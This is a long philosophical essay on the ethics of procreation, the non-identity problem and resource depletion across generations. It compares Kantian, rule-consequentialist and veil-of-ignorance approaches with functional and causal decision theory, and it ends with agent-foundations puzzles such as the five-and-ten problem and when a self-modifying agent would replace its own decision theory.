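Not everyone agrees that the outcome would be bad. In *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, Parfit imagines that everyone chooses to live for a thousand years by a method that makes them unable to have children. Some pessimists see nothing wrong with this, because they think most lives contain too much suffering. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Parenthood and Procreation* (2012), philosophers mostly debate whether having children is ever impermissible, and seldom whether it is a duty. David Benatar, for example, holds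 that coming into existence is always a harm.

Even if extinction would be terrible, the argument rules out too much. Parfit (2004), in *What We Could Rationally Will*, describes people who have no children so that they can spend more time and energy working for humanity's future. If everyone adopted this maxim, humanity would have no future to work for. A test that rules out maxims that defeat themselves when everyone adopts them would therefore rule out this one, which Parfit thinks would clearly be a mistake. Giving to the poor is different because, if everyone gave enough, there would be no poor people left to give to, but the givers would have achieved their aim.

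Parfit notes that Kant's test works best when each act has about the same effects however many people do it. Childlessness does not meet this condition. One more childless couple makes almost no difference to a large population, but if only one fertile couple were left, their choice would decide whether humanity survived.

Pogge (2011) answers a reader who asked whether Kant's ethics requires people to have children. Using an idea from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, he asks whether a person can will that everyone be *permitted* to remain childless, rather than that everyone remain childless. She can, because enough people would choose to have children anyway.

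Another solution is to put the condition into the maxim: "Have no children while enough others do." Kant's examples are mostly simple maxims, but Hare argues, in a passage that Tomasik quotes, that a principle can be universal without being simple. If everyone accepted this one, people would start having children whenever too few others did, so humanity would survive.

Couples would still have to coordinate. If every couple waits to see what the others do, none will have children. Suppose there are 1,000 couples, and at least 600 of them must have children to sustain the population. If each couple has children with probability 0.65, about 650 will do so, and the chance that fewer than 600 do is less than one in a thousand. Couples could instead decide based on how much they want children, as Umberto's similarity group does, which would leave fewer of them disappointed.

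### What the condition costs

The same kind of condition can excuse conduct that the question "What if everyone did that?" is meant to rule out. Everyone could follow "Evade taxes while enough others pay" without bankrupting the state, or "Stay at home while enough of Stephen's other supporters vote" without making Stephen lose the election. Pogge's test has a similar weakness, since Molly could will that everyone be permitted to stay at home if she knew that enough supporters would vote anyway.

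Adding more detailed conditions to a maxim can excuse almost anything. Parfit's later work *On What Matters* contains an example that *Maxims and Morally Relevant Descriptions* (2010) repeats. A thief takes the wallet of a woman who happens to be wearing white, snacking on strawberries and just finishing Spinoza's *Ethics*. If the thief's maxim is to steal in exactly these circumstances, he can will that everyone adopt it, because hardly anyone will ever have the chance to act on it.

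A defender of the test could say that "while enough others do" is acceptable when the others are glad to do their part. Most parents want their children, but few people want to pay taxes, so a childless person takes less advantage of others than a tax evader does. This distinction is plausible, but it relies on a judgement about fairness, which is the kind of judgement the test was supposed to produce. It also may not fully excuse childless people, since other people's children will help support them when they are old.

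The permission also depends on what others want. If so many people stopped wanting children that humanity was in danger, nobody could will that everyone be permitted to remain childless, and the condition in the maxim would fail too. Everyone able to have children might then lose the permission at once, even if a few more births would be enough, so the maxim would have to specify who should have children.

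### Consistency without dependence

None of these arguments assumes that a person's choice is linked to her parents' choice. Hare requires her to judge the two choices consistently, whatever caused them. In one of his examples, scientists have a drug that turns a kitten embryo into a being with a human mind and body. If Hare discovered he had begun life this way, he would be glad that nobody had aborted the embryo, and would conclude that he should not abort another one like it. His conclusion would hold even if the people who gave the drug did not reason as he does.

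Several objections to the decision-theoretic argument therefore do not apply to Hare's. The chooser isn't trying to make her own existence more likely, so it does not matter that she already exists, that natural selection contains no model of her, or that her parents conceived her by accident. A founder with no parents could also use the argument if he was glad that something had created him and thought someone could do the same for others.

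FDT and Hare's rule also count different benefits. In Procreation, a childless life is worth 10 to the son and life with a child is worth 3. Let q be the probability that his father's choice came from the same function as his own, and let w be the value of his child's life. Under FDT, a selfish son should have the child if q exceeds 0.7, whatever w is. Under Hare's rule, if only he and the child are affected, he should have the child if 3 + w exceeds 10, so his decision depends on whether w exceeds 7 and not on q.

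| q | w | Selfish FDT agent | Hare's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | Have a child | Have a child |
| 0.9 | 3 | Have a child | Stay childless |
| 0 | 10 | Stay childless | Have a child |
| 0 | 3 | Stay childless | Stay childless |

Universalizing and FDT also differ about universal childlessness. A universalizer imagines everyone remaining childless, whereas an FDT agent imagines only her similarity group doing so. If one person in a thousand decides as she does, their joint decision to have no children will hardly affect the size of the next generation, and she can see this without adding a condition to her maxim.

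One weakness of arguments from consistency is that a person can satisfy them by changing how she judges her parents' decision to have her. If she decides that they did something good for her that they had no duty to do, she can be glad of it and remain childless without contradicting herself. An FDT agent cannot escape this way, because the probability that her parents' decision came from the same procedure as hers does not depend on whether she approves of it.

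## Resource depletion and rules that decide who will live

A community that changes its energy policy also changes who will be born. Parfit explains why in *The Non-Identity Problem*, a chapter of *Reasons and Persons* (1984). You would never have existed if your parents had not conceived within a month of when they did, and even a few seconds' delay would almost certainly have meant a different sperm. A large policy affects where people work, whom they marry and when they go to bed, so it gradually changes which children they have. Parfit's example in *Energy Policy and the Further Future* is the British miners' strike of 1974, which made television close down an hour early and so changed the timing of thousands of conceptions. After a century or two, probably nobody alive under one policy would have been born under the other.

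A universalizer who asks what would happen if everyone used up resources therefore can't assume that the same people will live under each rule.

### The Risky Policy and Depletion

In the Risky Policy case, a community chooses between two energy policies, both safe for at least three centuries. It chooses the riskier one, which raises living standards a little over the next century but buries nuclear waste where an earthquake may eventually release it. Many centuries later, an earthquake releases radiation that gives thousands of people an incurable disease, which kills them at about the age of 40 but has no effects before then. If the community had chosen the safe policy, these people would never have existed, and others would have lived instead. Since their lives are still worth living, the choice was not worse for them.

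Depletion is a less dramatic case. A community uses up certain resources and lives slightly better for two centuries than it would have if it had conserved them, but much worse for many centuries after that. Again, the people in those later centuries have lives worth living, and none of them would have existed if the community had conserved.

The non-identity problem is to explain what is wrong with such choices if they are worse for nobody. The objection is easier to state when a technician is too lazy to check a tank of nuclear waste, and the tank leaks two centuries later. The people harmed by the leak would have been born even if he had checked the tank, so he made them worse off. Parfit thinks the objection to the Risky Policy is just as strong, and calls this the No-Difference View.

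Parfit supports it with an example about medical testing. Two programmes would each prevent 1,000 of the 2,000 cases a year of a certain disability, but the government can fund only one. Under the first, doctors treat pregnant women, and their children are born without the disability. Under the second, doctors advise women to wait two months before conceiving, and the women have different children, who don't have the disability. If the government cancels the first programme, 1,000 people a year will have a disability that doctors could have prevented. If it cancels the second, 1,000 people a year will have the disability but would never have existed if the programme had gone ahead. Parfit thinks the programmes are equally worthwhile, and knows more people who agree than who disagree.

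Parfit therefore proposed a principle called Q. Under Q, if two outcomes would contain the same number of people, the outcome whose people have the lower quality of life is worse. Q does not apply when the numbers differ. Parfit used the name "Theory X" for the wider principle that would also cover those cases, but he had not found it.

Some philosophers deny that these choices are wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem*, David Boonin thinks that we condemn them because we confuse them with ordinary choices, in which a low quality of life usually means that someone has become worse off. But people who have the distinction clearly in mind still think depletion wrong, according to the same entry. In *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, Pummer (2024) bases the objection on what the created lives contain. On this view, the suffering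 in a life gives us a reason that can require us not to create it, while the happiness in it only helps to make creating it permissible.

### Two generations of equal size

Suppose there are two generations of 1,000 people each. The first generation consists of the same people under both policies, but who is in the second depends on the policy.

| Policy | Each person in the first generation | Each person in the second generation | Total | Average |
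|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depletion | 12 | 6 | 18,000 | 9 |
| Conservation | 10 | 10 | 20,000 | 10 |

Conservation gives the higher total and average. Yet under depletion, nobody is worse off than she would have been under conservation. People in the first generation have 12 instead of 10, and people in the second have a life worth 6 instead of no life. The only people who are worse off than they could have been are the first generation under conservation. Someone who thinks that an outcome can be bad only by being worse for somebody will therefore object to conservation but not to depletion.

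One response is to count being brought into existence as a benefit. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit describes a "wide" principle on which the best outcome gives people the greatest total benefit, whoever they are. Depletion benefits the second generation, but less than conservation would have benefited the people who would have lived instead. With these numbers the principle favours conservation, by 20,000 to 18,000.

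Parfit also considers a second method, which adds up what each policy gives the people who live under it, compared with the other policy. For one person in each generation, depletion provides 2 + 6 = 8 and conservation provides −2 + 10 = 8, so the policies tie. This method counts the first generation's 2 twice, as a gain under depletion and as a loss under conservation. Parfit prefers the first method, partly because the second leads to contradictions in other cases.

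### Kavka's slave child

In *The Paradox of Future Individuals* (1982), the philosopher Gregory Kavka looked for an objection that doesn't depend on comparing outcomes. He imagined a couple who sign a contract to conceive a child and hand it over at birth to a rich man as a slave, for $50,000. The child's life will be hard but worth living. Without the contract, the couple would have had a different child or none.

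Kant held that we must never treat people merely as means. Kavka revises this to forbid treating either rational beings or *their creation* merely as a means. The couple break the revised rule because they create a person in order to be paid for him, even though he is no worse off.

The rule does not apply as easily to depletion. In *Non-identity, Sufficiency and Exploitation*, Rendall (2011) reports Parfit's reply that people who use up resources or bury nuclear waste are not using future people. The couple get nothing unless the child exists, whereas the first generation would still have its 12 without a second generation. Rendall notes that public debt is an important exception, because a government that borrows relies on later taxpayers to repay the loan. *Whose Problem Is Non-Identity?* (2015) defends a broader view of wronging, on which an agent can mistreat someone even if the mistreatment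 is not a means to any of the agent's ends.

Kavka also objected that the couple extort an unfair price for the child's existence, and Rendall thinks this objection applies more widely. A doctor who overcharges for a life-saving operation exploits the patient, even though the patient gains more than the doctor does. Similarly, people may be free to have no children, but if they have one, they must not take more than their share of the benefits. Rendall compares a generation that depletes resources to a trustee who takes a bribe to give an inheritance to one heir instead of another. The chosen heir is better off, but the trustee has still taken something that belonged to the heirs.

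This explains what is wrong with depletion if each generation is entitled to an equal share, which is 10 per person in the example. But the conclusion depends on that entitlement, as Rendall acknowledges, and the share owed to later generations varies between theories of justice.

### Who is the next generation?

Rule consequentialists judge a whole code of rules by its results, so they don't need to identify a victim. But Hooker's formula, which considers what would happen if most people in "each new generation" internalized a code, is ambiguous when the code affects who is born. A code that permits depletion leads to different children being born than one that forbids it, whereas the phrase suggests a fixed group of pupils who could learn either code. When teachers in the first generation choose between the two codes, they also choose which of two sets of 1,000 children will exist.

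"Each new generation" must therefore mean whoever is born if people accept the code. On this reading, a rule consequentialist can still prefer conservation, but she can't defend it by saying that each person does better under the best code, because most people in later generations would exist under only one of the codes.

She also needs a view about population size, because a code can affect how many people are born. Suppose the code that permits depletion also leads to larger families, so that the second generation has 2,000 people instead of 1,000. Depletion now gives a total of 24,000 and an average of 8, compared with 20,000 and 10 under conservation. Depletion gives the higher total if it makes the second generation more than 4/3 the size of the first, and the higher average if it makes the second generation less than half the size of the first. Hooker's extra weight for the worst off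 favours conservation when the population sizes are equal, but it does not settle how to trade population size against quality of life.

Tim Mulgan has developed a rule consequentialism for these problems. His central question in *How should utilitarians think about the future?* (2017) is "What moral code should we teach the next generation?" According to the *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of his earlier book *Future People*, a theory of what individuals owe to the future must respect three intuitions: it is wrong to make future people suffer gratuitously, it is wrong for a generation to do this to later generations, and there is no general obligation either to have children or not to.

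Mulgan, in *Rule Consequentialism and Non-identity*, argues that rule consequentialism can accommodate the intuition that acts are bad because they are bad for someone, without giving up the No-Difference View. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the argument, people new to the subject tend to make two mistakes. They think that the same people will live whichever policy we choose, and that a choice can be wrong only if it is worse for someone. The mistakes cancel out, so people who make both still conclude correctly that depletion is wrong. Since both mistakes come naturally, they are easy to teach, and Mulgan suggests that the best code will include them.

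One difficulty is that people may correct only one of the two mistakes. Someone who learns how conception works, but still thinks every wrong needs a victim, will conclude that depletion is harmless. The alternative is to teach Q, which is harder to learn but does not rely on an error. Suppose that, with probability d, people will discover the mistake about conception and choose depletion, which lowers the total by 2 for each pair of people. If teaching Q lowers the total by c per pair, the best code includes Q when c is less than 2d. Mulgan's proposal therefore works best while few people know about the non-identity problem. Parfit was tempted by a similar concealment, and thought it might be better if officials who decide about nuclear energy did not know about the problem.

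Even if the mistakes are worth teaching, they do not explain why depletion is wrong. In Mulgan's theory, depletion is wrong because the best code forbids it, and that code is best because of the lives that would result. We still compare different sets of people, but we do so when we choose the code.

### Behind a veil of ignorance

Another way to choose fairly between generations is to imagine choosing from behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing who you are. This method, which John Rawls made famous, lets a self-interested person choose impartially. Suppose she assumes that she will exist and is equally likely to be anyone who does. If the two generations are the same size, depletion is worth 9 to her and conservation 10, so she chooses conservation.

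Parfit objects to the assumption that the person choosing a principle will exist whatever she chooses. If the principle affects how many people live, this is like assuming that one will be a man when choosing a principle that disadvantages women. The bias can be extreme. In one imagined future, the last generation consists of ten people who suffer agony for fifty years. In another, it consists of ten million people who suffer the same agony for one day less. Someone sure to exist in either case would choose the second future to avoid one day of pain, although it contains almost a million times as much suffering.

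An obvious repair is to suppose that she might never exist. In the version where depletion doubles the second generation, depletion also raises the number of places she might occupy from 2,000 to 3,000. If never existing counts as 0, she will compare totals and choose depletion, by 24,000 to 20,000, whereas if she were sure to exist, she would compare averages and choose conservation, by 10 to 8. The assumption about whether she is sure to exist also separated the total from the average in the family of N generations.

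Parfit rejects the repair as well. He argues that we can imagine a history in which we never lived, but we cannot suppose that we might never live in the actual one. He concludes that the veil of ignorance is no use for deciding how many people there should be. Thomas (2016), in *Topics in Population Ethics*, defends its use in population ethics.

The objection is weaker against updateless choice than against the veil. Someone facing Prometheus's boxes can know that she exists and still rank histories in which she never exists. But the veil was supposed to turn self-interest into impartiality, and she has no interests to consider in a history where she never lives.

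### Applying the rule backwards

Suppose a woman in the second generation looks back on the depletion that led to her existence. If she counts only her own life and sets never existing at 0, depletion was worth 6 to her and conservation would have been worth 0, so she has reason to endorse depletion. If she counts everyone equally, she has no reason to endorse it, because conservation would have been better by 2,000.

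Moderate partiality towards herself does not change the impartial answer. If she counts her own life w times as much as anyone else's, she will prefer depletion only if w exceeds 1 + 1,000/3, or about 334. But everyone else alive with her also exists only because of depletion. If she gives their lives the same extra weight as her own, a weight just over 4/3 is enough for her to prefer depletion.

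Her attitude to a past decision gives her no reason to act under CDT, but it might under FDT if earlier generations belonged to her similarity group. Suppose that each generation faces the same choice, and that the woman's decision function determines what her whole generation does. Depleting raises a generation's own level by 2 and lowers the level it leaves to the next by 4. The first generation inherits 10, so if it depletes, it lives at 12 and leaves 6. The second can then conserve, living at 6 and leaving 6, or deplete, living at 8 and leaving 2. If the woman is selfish, under CDT she should deplete to gain the extra 2.

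Suppose the same people would be born whatever anyone chose. Let q be the probability that the first generation's decision came from the same function as hers, and assume that the first generation otherwise depleted the resource. If the function returns "deplete", she lives at 8. If it returns "conserve", she lives at 10 with probability q and at 6 otherwise, so her expected value is 6 + 4q. A selfish FDT agent should therefore conserve if q exceeds 1/2, because the function that leads her to conserve probably led the first generation to conserve too.

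This reason disappears if a different policy would have meant different people. When the function returns "conserve", she has a probability q of never existing, so her expected value is 6(1 − q). This is less than 8 for every q, so she should deplete. A stronger link between the generations now strengthens the case for depletion, whereas before it strengthened the case for conservation.

An impartial FDT agent's choice doesn't depend on who is born. If three generations all follow the same function, then counting one person from each, depleting gives a total of 12 + 8 + 4 = 24 and conserving gives 30, so she should conserve.

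### Do earlier generations belong in the group?

The value of q is probably small for real generations. Most people who burned coal in the nineteenth century did not consider how their choice would affect people centuries later, and many could not have known, so they decided by a different procedure and with different information from the woman's. The first generation to face a choice about a resource also can't reason that it owes its existence to earlier depletion of that resource. A national policy results from many people's decisions, so it would depend on the woman's function only if enough of those people reasoned as she does.

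If earlier generations did belong in the group, the consequences would extend beyond resources. Almost any large decision changes who is born, so a selfish agent would have a reason to repeat whatever her ancestors did, whenever their reasoning was enough like hers. Many people alive today would not exist without slavery or the Holocaust. An agent whose ancestors had supported such a crime by reasoning like hers would have a selfish reason to support another. A theorist could shrink the similarity group to avoid this result, but would then be using moral convictions to decide who belongs in it, as Greene and Levinstein did when they set *sim*.

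The selfish argument also relies on a doubtful claim about probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a proposal by the philosopher Melinda Roberts, who points out that before the first generation chose, any particular later person was extremely unlikely to be born under either policy. Each policy could have led to that person's conception, but only through a precise series of accidents. Roberts therefore argues that choices like depletion can make future people worse off.

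The same point matters for updateless choice, which uses the probabilities from before the observation. Let ε be the woman's tiny chance of being born under either policy, and let q be 1. "Deplete" is then worth 8ε to her and "conserve" is worth 10ε, so even a selfish updateless agent should conserve. The argument for depletion gave a different answer because it used her knowledge that depletion had led to her conception, but still treated her existence as something her decision could put at risk.

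Procreation and the Prometheus case do not have this weakness. A father who stays childless reduces his son's chance of existing to zero, and Prometheus creates far more one-boxers than two-boxers. Depletion changes who is born without making people like the woman more likely to be born in general. If depletion doubled the size of the second generation, it might double her chance too. "Deplete" would then be worth 16ε, and a selfish agent would again have a reason to choose it.

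### Can later people waive their complaint?

People who owe their lives to depletion may seem to have no grounds to complain about it. Parfit discusses a man, born when his mother was 14, who wrote an angry letter to *The Times* after a politician welcomed a fall in teenage pregnancies. The man's early years with his mother had been hard, but his life was now well worth living, and he resented the suggestion that it would have been better if he had never been born.

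Suppose someone tells the man that his mother violated his right to a good start in life. He can answer that he waives this right, just as a person who proposes marriage waives some of her privacy. People who die at 40 because of the Risky Policy might also waive their rights. They would regret dying young, but they would not regret the policy, because they would never have lived without it. Parfit does not assume that everyone would react this way, so an appeal to rights may still have some force.

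A waiver cannot remove the other objection, that somebody else could have had a better life. Parfit separates the two objections by comparing two women with inherited diseases. Any child Jane has will die of her disease at about 40. Ruth's disease kills only males, and she could pay for a treatment that would guarantee a daughter. Ruth saves the money and has a son, who will die at about 40. Both children are glad to be alive and could waive any complaint, but Ruth's choice is more objectionable because she could have had a child who would not die young. Like Ruth, a community that chooses depletion could instead have had different descendants with better lives.

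The man's gladness also doesn't commit him to thinking that his mother made the better choice. Parfit holds that the man could accept that waiting would have been better without regretting that he was born. Hare argued from gladness to a duty to do the same for others, but being glad of a policy doesn't even show that it was the better of the two, since the people born under conservation would be glad of their policy too. Any policy that leads to lives worth living will produce people willing to waive their complaints, so their willingness doesn't help us choose between policies.

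Some philosophers deny that gladness is a waiver. David Velleman holds that a child who is glad to have been born has not given up his birthright. Rendall argues that even a real waiver should sometimes have no effect. If a town has 10 flats for 1,000 applicants, and tenants may give up their right to a habitable flat, those willing to accept squalor will get the flats, and each will be glad that the law allowed it. But tenants as a class will do worse than they should, and landlords better. The law therefore makes the right inalienable, and Rendall would treat the rights of future people in the same way.

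An objector can reply that the disappointed applicants are real people, whereas nobody is disappointed when different people are born. Rendall answers with the example of scalpers who buy up baseball tickets and resell them at a high price. Even if the fans who miss out have no grievance, the scalpers exploit their buyers by taking part of the benefit that buyers normally get from a sale. This is plausible, but the argument again depends on the buyers being entitled to that benefit, so we cannot reject the waiver without first deciding what each generation owes the next.

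The choice between waiving and refusing can itself be a policy. Suppose the first generation would deplete only if it predicted that the second would waive its complaint. This resembles blackmail, where blackmailers usually leave alone a person they expect to refuse, so she keeps her money. But if the second generation's policy is to refuse, the first will conserve, and other people will live at 10 instead of the second generation. A member of the second generation who cares only about her own existence should therefore waive if she is sure that conservation would have replaced her, while an impartial member should refuse.

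## A decision theory that evaluates itself

An agent that can rewrite its own program, or build a successor to act for it, has to ask whether to keep its current decision theory. None of the people in the earlier cases asked this. To answer, the agent must compare decision theories, and it can only do so using the theory it already has.

If that theory is FDT, the agent supposes that its decision function returns "keep FDT", then that it returns "replace FDT", and compares the results. At least one of these suppositions is a counterpossible, meaning that it is mathematically impossible, like 7 + 5 = 13. Counterpossibles cause the most trouble for an agent that can study its own program, because the agent may be able to prove what it will do.

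### What follows from a false premise

"If the coin had landed tails, I would have lost" makes sense because the coin could have landed tails. A false mathematical premise could not have been true, and in ordinary logic anything follows from it, which logicians call the principle of explosion. Say an agent's function returns 1 for taking one box and 2 for taking both, and that it in fact returns 1. If we suppose that it returns 2, then 1 = 2. Subtracting 1 from each side gives 0 = 1, and multiplying by a million gives 0 = 1,000,000, so an empty box contains a million dollars.

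In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz points out that mathematicians reason this way in proofs by contradiction. They suppose, for example, that there is a largest prime, accept whatever follows, and stop when they reach an absurdity. If FDT's suppositions work the same way, box B would be empty if the function returned "both boxes", but it would also contain a million dollars and "a round square", so the agent could not rank her options.

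Soares and Fallenstein ran into this problem when they tried to define updateless choice exactly. Their algorithm goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each one, it looks for a policy and a proof, in ordinary arithmetic, that the outcome follows if the agent's program returns that policy. It returns the first such policy it finds. Nobody has to list the agent's copies in advance, because a proof about the outcome must account for them.

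Suppose High, Med and Low would yield 3, 2 and 1, and the algorithm evaluates a program that always returns Low. Arithmetic proves that the program does not return Med, so it also proves, vacuously, that if the program returns Med, the outcome is 3. The algorithm may then choose Med as the best policy.

### The five-and-ten problem

A false premise can also mislead an agent about its own choice. *Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, illustrates this with an agent that can take $5 or $10. The agent knows its own program and the rules that determine its payoff, and it searches for proofs about what each choice would yield. It takes the $5 if it finds a proof that doing so yields more, and otherwise takes the $10.

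Let P be the statement "If the agent takes the $5, it gets 5, and if it takes the $10, it gets 0." The trouble arises as follows:

1. Suppose the agent finds a proof of P. It will then take the $5, because 5 is more than 0.
2. The first half of P is then true, since taking the $5 yields 5.
3. The second half is true as well. The agent does not take the $10, and a false premise implies anything.
4. So if P is provable, P is true. The agent's proof system can follow this reasoning and prove it.
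5. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, states that a system which proves "if P is provable, then P is true" also proves P. Given enough time, the agent therefore finds a proof of P and takes the $5.

Every step is valid, and P is true. But P is true only because the agent never takes the $10, so it gives no information about what the $10 would have been worth. Demski and Garrabrant call this a "spurious proof".

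A commenter in *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem*, an online discussion, observes that proving "I will take the $5" is not the same as taking it. The program could include a "chicken rule" that makes it take the other amount if it ever proves which one it will take. The agent would then make any such proof's conclusion false, so a consistent proof system cannot contain one. As a result, the agent cannot disprove either premise, "I take the $5" or "I take the $10".

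Soares and Fallenstein's algorithm has similar protection when it evaluates itself. If it could prove that it would not choose some policy, it could also prove, by the principle of explosion, that this policy led to the best outcome, and it would choose the policy after all. However, the algorithm has to know whether a proof exists, which no real computer can always determine. Soares and Fallenstein offer it as a definition of good choice, not a practical program.

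An agent that is only 95 per cent sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still make the same mistake when it reasons about that case. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes a similar trap for agents that set probabilities for mathematical claims much as a market sets prices. A trader in this market can bet that an action would turn out badly. If the agent avoids the action as a result, the trader never loses the bet and can make it again in the next round.

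One remedy is to make the agent occasionally take each action at random. If it takes the $10 once in a hundred times, it will learn what the $10 is worth. But random exploration can hide the dependence that FDT is meant to account for. Suppose two copies of an agent play the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma many times for the earlier payoffs of $5, $1, $10 and $0. Both normally defect, and each cooperates at random, independently of the other, in one round in a hundred. Cooperating yields 0.01 × $5 = $0.05 on average, and defecting yields 0.01 × $10 + 0.99 × $1 = $1.09. Each copy learns to go on defecting, because its random choices, unlike its considered ones, do not match its twin's.

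### Probabilities for an impossible output

Schwarz doubts that an agent's probabilities remain coherent under a counterpossible. Someone who supposes that her function returns 2 presumably remains certain of the axioms of arithmetic, which entail that it returns 1. She is then certain of the axioms but not of everything they entail, and no classical probability function allows this. Yudkowsky and Soares think that a theorem by the philosopher James Joyce, which derives expected utility maximization from simpler conditions on preferences, also applies to their theory, FDT. But Joyce's theorem assumes that probabilities stay coherent under a supposition.

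One reply is that an agent usually doesn't know its output while it is still deciding. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, treat "my policy returns *a*" as a sentence in the agent's own language that means roughly "I do *a*". To an agent that has not yet worked out its policy, this sentence is neither a contradiction nor a trivial truth. They hope to build on logical induction, a method that assigns probabilities to mathematical claims without requiring an agent to be certain of everything its beliefs imply, but they concede that it does not yet support a suitable version of updateless choice. The reply therefore explains how an agent can suppose that its policy returns *a*, but not which probabilities it should use under that supposition.

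Schwarz also asks how far the supposition extends, since a function's output is not limited to one time or place. A commenter gives the example of a plane whose three identical autopilots vote on every movement of the controls. Under CDT, an autopilot has almost no reason to prefer one command to another, because the other two will outvote it. Under FDT, it can suppose that all three send the same command. But it may then also have to suppose that they sent this command in similar conditions a moment ago, which contradicts its instrument readings.

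Schwarz replies that we can reason about a past that did not happen, but thinks it is crazy to evaluate a command only by its results in a situation we know is not real. Schwarz admits that a version with three human pilots is perplexing for CDT too.

Schwarz suggests replacing the mathematical falsehood with "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in the present decision problem". Some possible agents do choose A, so this supposition could be true and carries no risk of explosion. But it does not give FDT's verdict in every case. If a predictor has examined the chooser, it is natural to suppose that a different kind of chooser would have led to a different prediction. In Procreation, however, the father decided before his son existed, so supposing that the son is a different kind of agent implies nothing about the father. We would have to add that they would still be the same kind of agent.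 The mathematical supposition already includes this link, because a function cannot give two outputs for the same input.

### How would other functions change?

Even if an agent can suppose that her own function gives a different output, she still needs to know what happens to functions that merely resemble it. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, denies that there is any fact about this. On this view, there is no fact about whether my brother's function would change too if mine gave an output that it cannot give. A predictor who uses a rough model of me is not running my exact function, so FDT would make no recommendation even in Newcomb's problem.

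An obvious repair is to ask, for each possible output, what I would expect if I learned that my function returned it. Bentham's Bulldog answers that this turns FDT into updateless EDT. In the smoking lesion, learning that my function returned "smoke" would be evidence that I had the lesion, so I would abstain, the verdict FDT was meant to avoid. Counting only the evidence about other algorithms doesn't help, because one of them might check whether I have the lesion and make me ill if I do.

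It is also unclear when two physical systems run the same algorithm. In an example that Bentham's Bulldog takes from MacAskill, a foreign calculator shows a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and vice versa. The two calculators run the same algorithm if the minus sign means "positive" in that country, and otherwise they don't. MacAskill adds that some process in the American economy might happen to have the same structure as an FDT agent's algorithm. The agent then couldn't suppose a different output from its algorithm without also supposing a different economy, even though the economy has nothing to do with its choice.

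A reader of the post replied that a large philosophical literature covers how different physical systems can realize the same process, and that the two calculators run one algorithm with different labels. One can also sometimes prove a link between procedures that are not identical. Suppose one twin sits in a red room and the other in a blue room, and their reasoning uses the colours only as names. Swapping "red" and "blue" throughout a record of one twin's reasoning produces a valid record of the other's, so they must reach the same decision.

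These replies are convincing for exact copies and for procedures that differ only in their labels, so the claim that FDT never has a recommendation is too strong. But the replies do not apply to people whose reasoning is only partly similar, such as the members of Molly's similarity group, and the criticism still holds in those cases.

### Decisions as structural equations

Sjölander avoids counterpossibles by making the agent's decision theory a variable in a causal model. The model has one equation for each variable, which gives its value in terms of its causes and a random term. In Newcomb's problem, let A be 1 if the agent takes both boxes and 0 if she takes one, and let Y be 1 if the predictor expects her to take both and 0 otherwise. With the usual prizes, her payoff is

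U = 1,000A + 1,000,000(1 − Y)

A depends on her decision theory, D, and on her beliefs. Y may also depend on D. To find what would happen if she followed another theory, we delete the equation for D, set D to that theory and recalculate the variables that depend on it. She could have learned a different theory, so we are not supposing anything impossible.

Sjölander proves that if agents have correct beliefs and their theory affects their utility only through their acts, the best theory is a new one, "personal decision theory", in which each agent maximizes her own utility instead of her population's average. For example, suppose that smoking is better for 60 per cent of people and not smoking is better for the rest. Each person gets 1 from her better option and 0 from the other. If everyone follows CDT as Sjölander defines it, everyone smokes and the average utility is 0.6, whereas the average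 is 1 if everyone follows personal decision theory.

The second condition fails in Newcomb's problem if D influences the prediction. Sjölander notes that it would also fail if following CDT made people so introspective that they became unhappy. The model does not cover FDT, and it assumes that agents act independently, so it can't yet represent the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma. It also doesn't settle whether changing the son's theory in Procreation changes his father's.

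### When an agent would replace its theory

CDT sometimes recommends its own replacement. Soares and Fallenstein describe a CDT agent about to play a Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy of itself. If both cooperate, each gets $2, and if both defect, each gets $1. If only one defects, the defector gets $3 and the other gets nothing. Before the copying, CDT recommends that the agent rewrite itself to cooperate, because both copies will inherit the change and get $2 instead of $1. After the copying, CDT recommends against the same change, since one copy's change has no effect on the other.

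A CDT agent would therefore choose a successor that takes account of links formed after the change but ignores earlier ones. Soares and Fallenstein show how someone could exploit this. A researcher obtains an agent's original program and can release a virus that will cost her and the agent $150 million each unless the agent pays her $100 million. She will release it only if she is confident that the agent will pay. The agent can install a patch that would make it refuse to pay.

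Under CDT, installing the patch does not affect what the researcher infers from the original program. If the agent is sure that the researcher will expect it to pay, the patch only increases its loss from $100 million to $150 million, so the agent would pay $49 million to avoid the patch. Under FDT, the instance that the researcher studies makes the same decision about the patch, so the agent installs it and the researcher never releases the virus.

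*reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* suggests that people can largely ignore this gap. It proposes committing now to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to earlier. Committing late makes little difference, because hardly anyone was predicting what we would do before we committed. But the gap matters in the Prometheus case and in Procreation, where any commitment comes too late to affect whether the chooser exists.

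### The guard and the inmate

The act version of FDT can recommend its own replacement too. Suppose an agent is about to play the same Prisoner's Dilemma against its copy, but a coin toss will make one of them the guard and the other the inmate. Each will learn its role before choosing, and the guard gets an extra $1 whatever happens.

Under the act version, the guard holds the inmate's choice fixed, because that choice is the function's output for a different input. If the inmate cooperates with probability p, cooperating is worth 2p + 1 to the guard and defecting is worth 3p + (1 − p) + 1 = 2p + 2. Defecting is worth $1 more for any value of p, and the same is true for the inmate. Both defect, so the guard gets $2 and the inmate gets $1.

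Before the copying, the agent expects an average of $1.50 if it keeps its theory. If it replaces the theory with a rule to cooperate in either role, it expects $2.50. It should therefore pay up to $1 for the replacement.

The policy version removes the reason to switch, because the agent compares complete plans for both roles:

| Guard's act | Inmate's act | Guard gets | Inmate gets | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
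| Cooperate | Cooperate | $3 | $2 | $2.50 |
| Defect | Cooperate | $4 | $0 | $2.00 |
| Cooperate | Defect | $1 | $3 | $2.00 |
| Defect | Defect | $2 | $1 | $1.50 |

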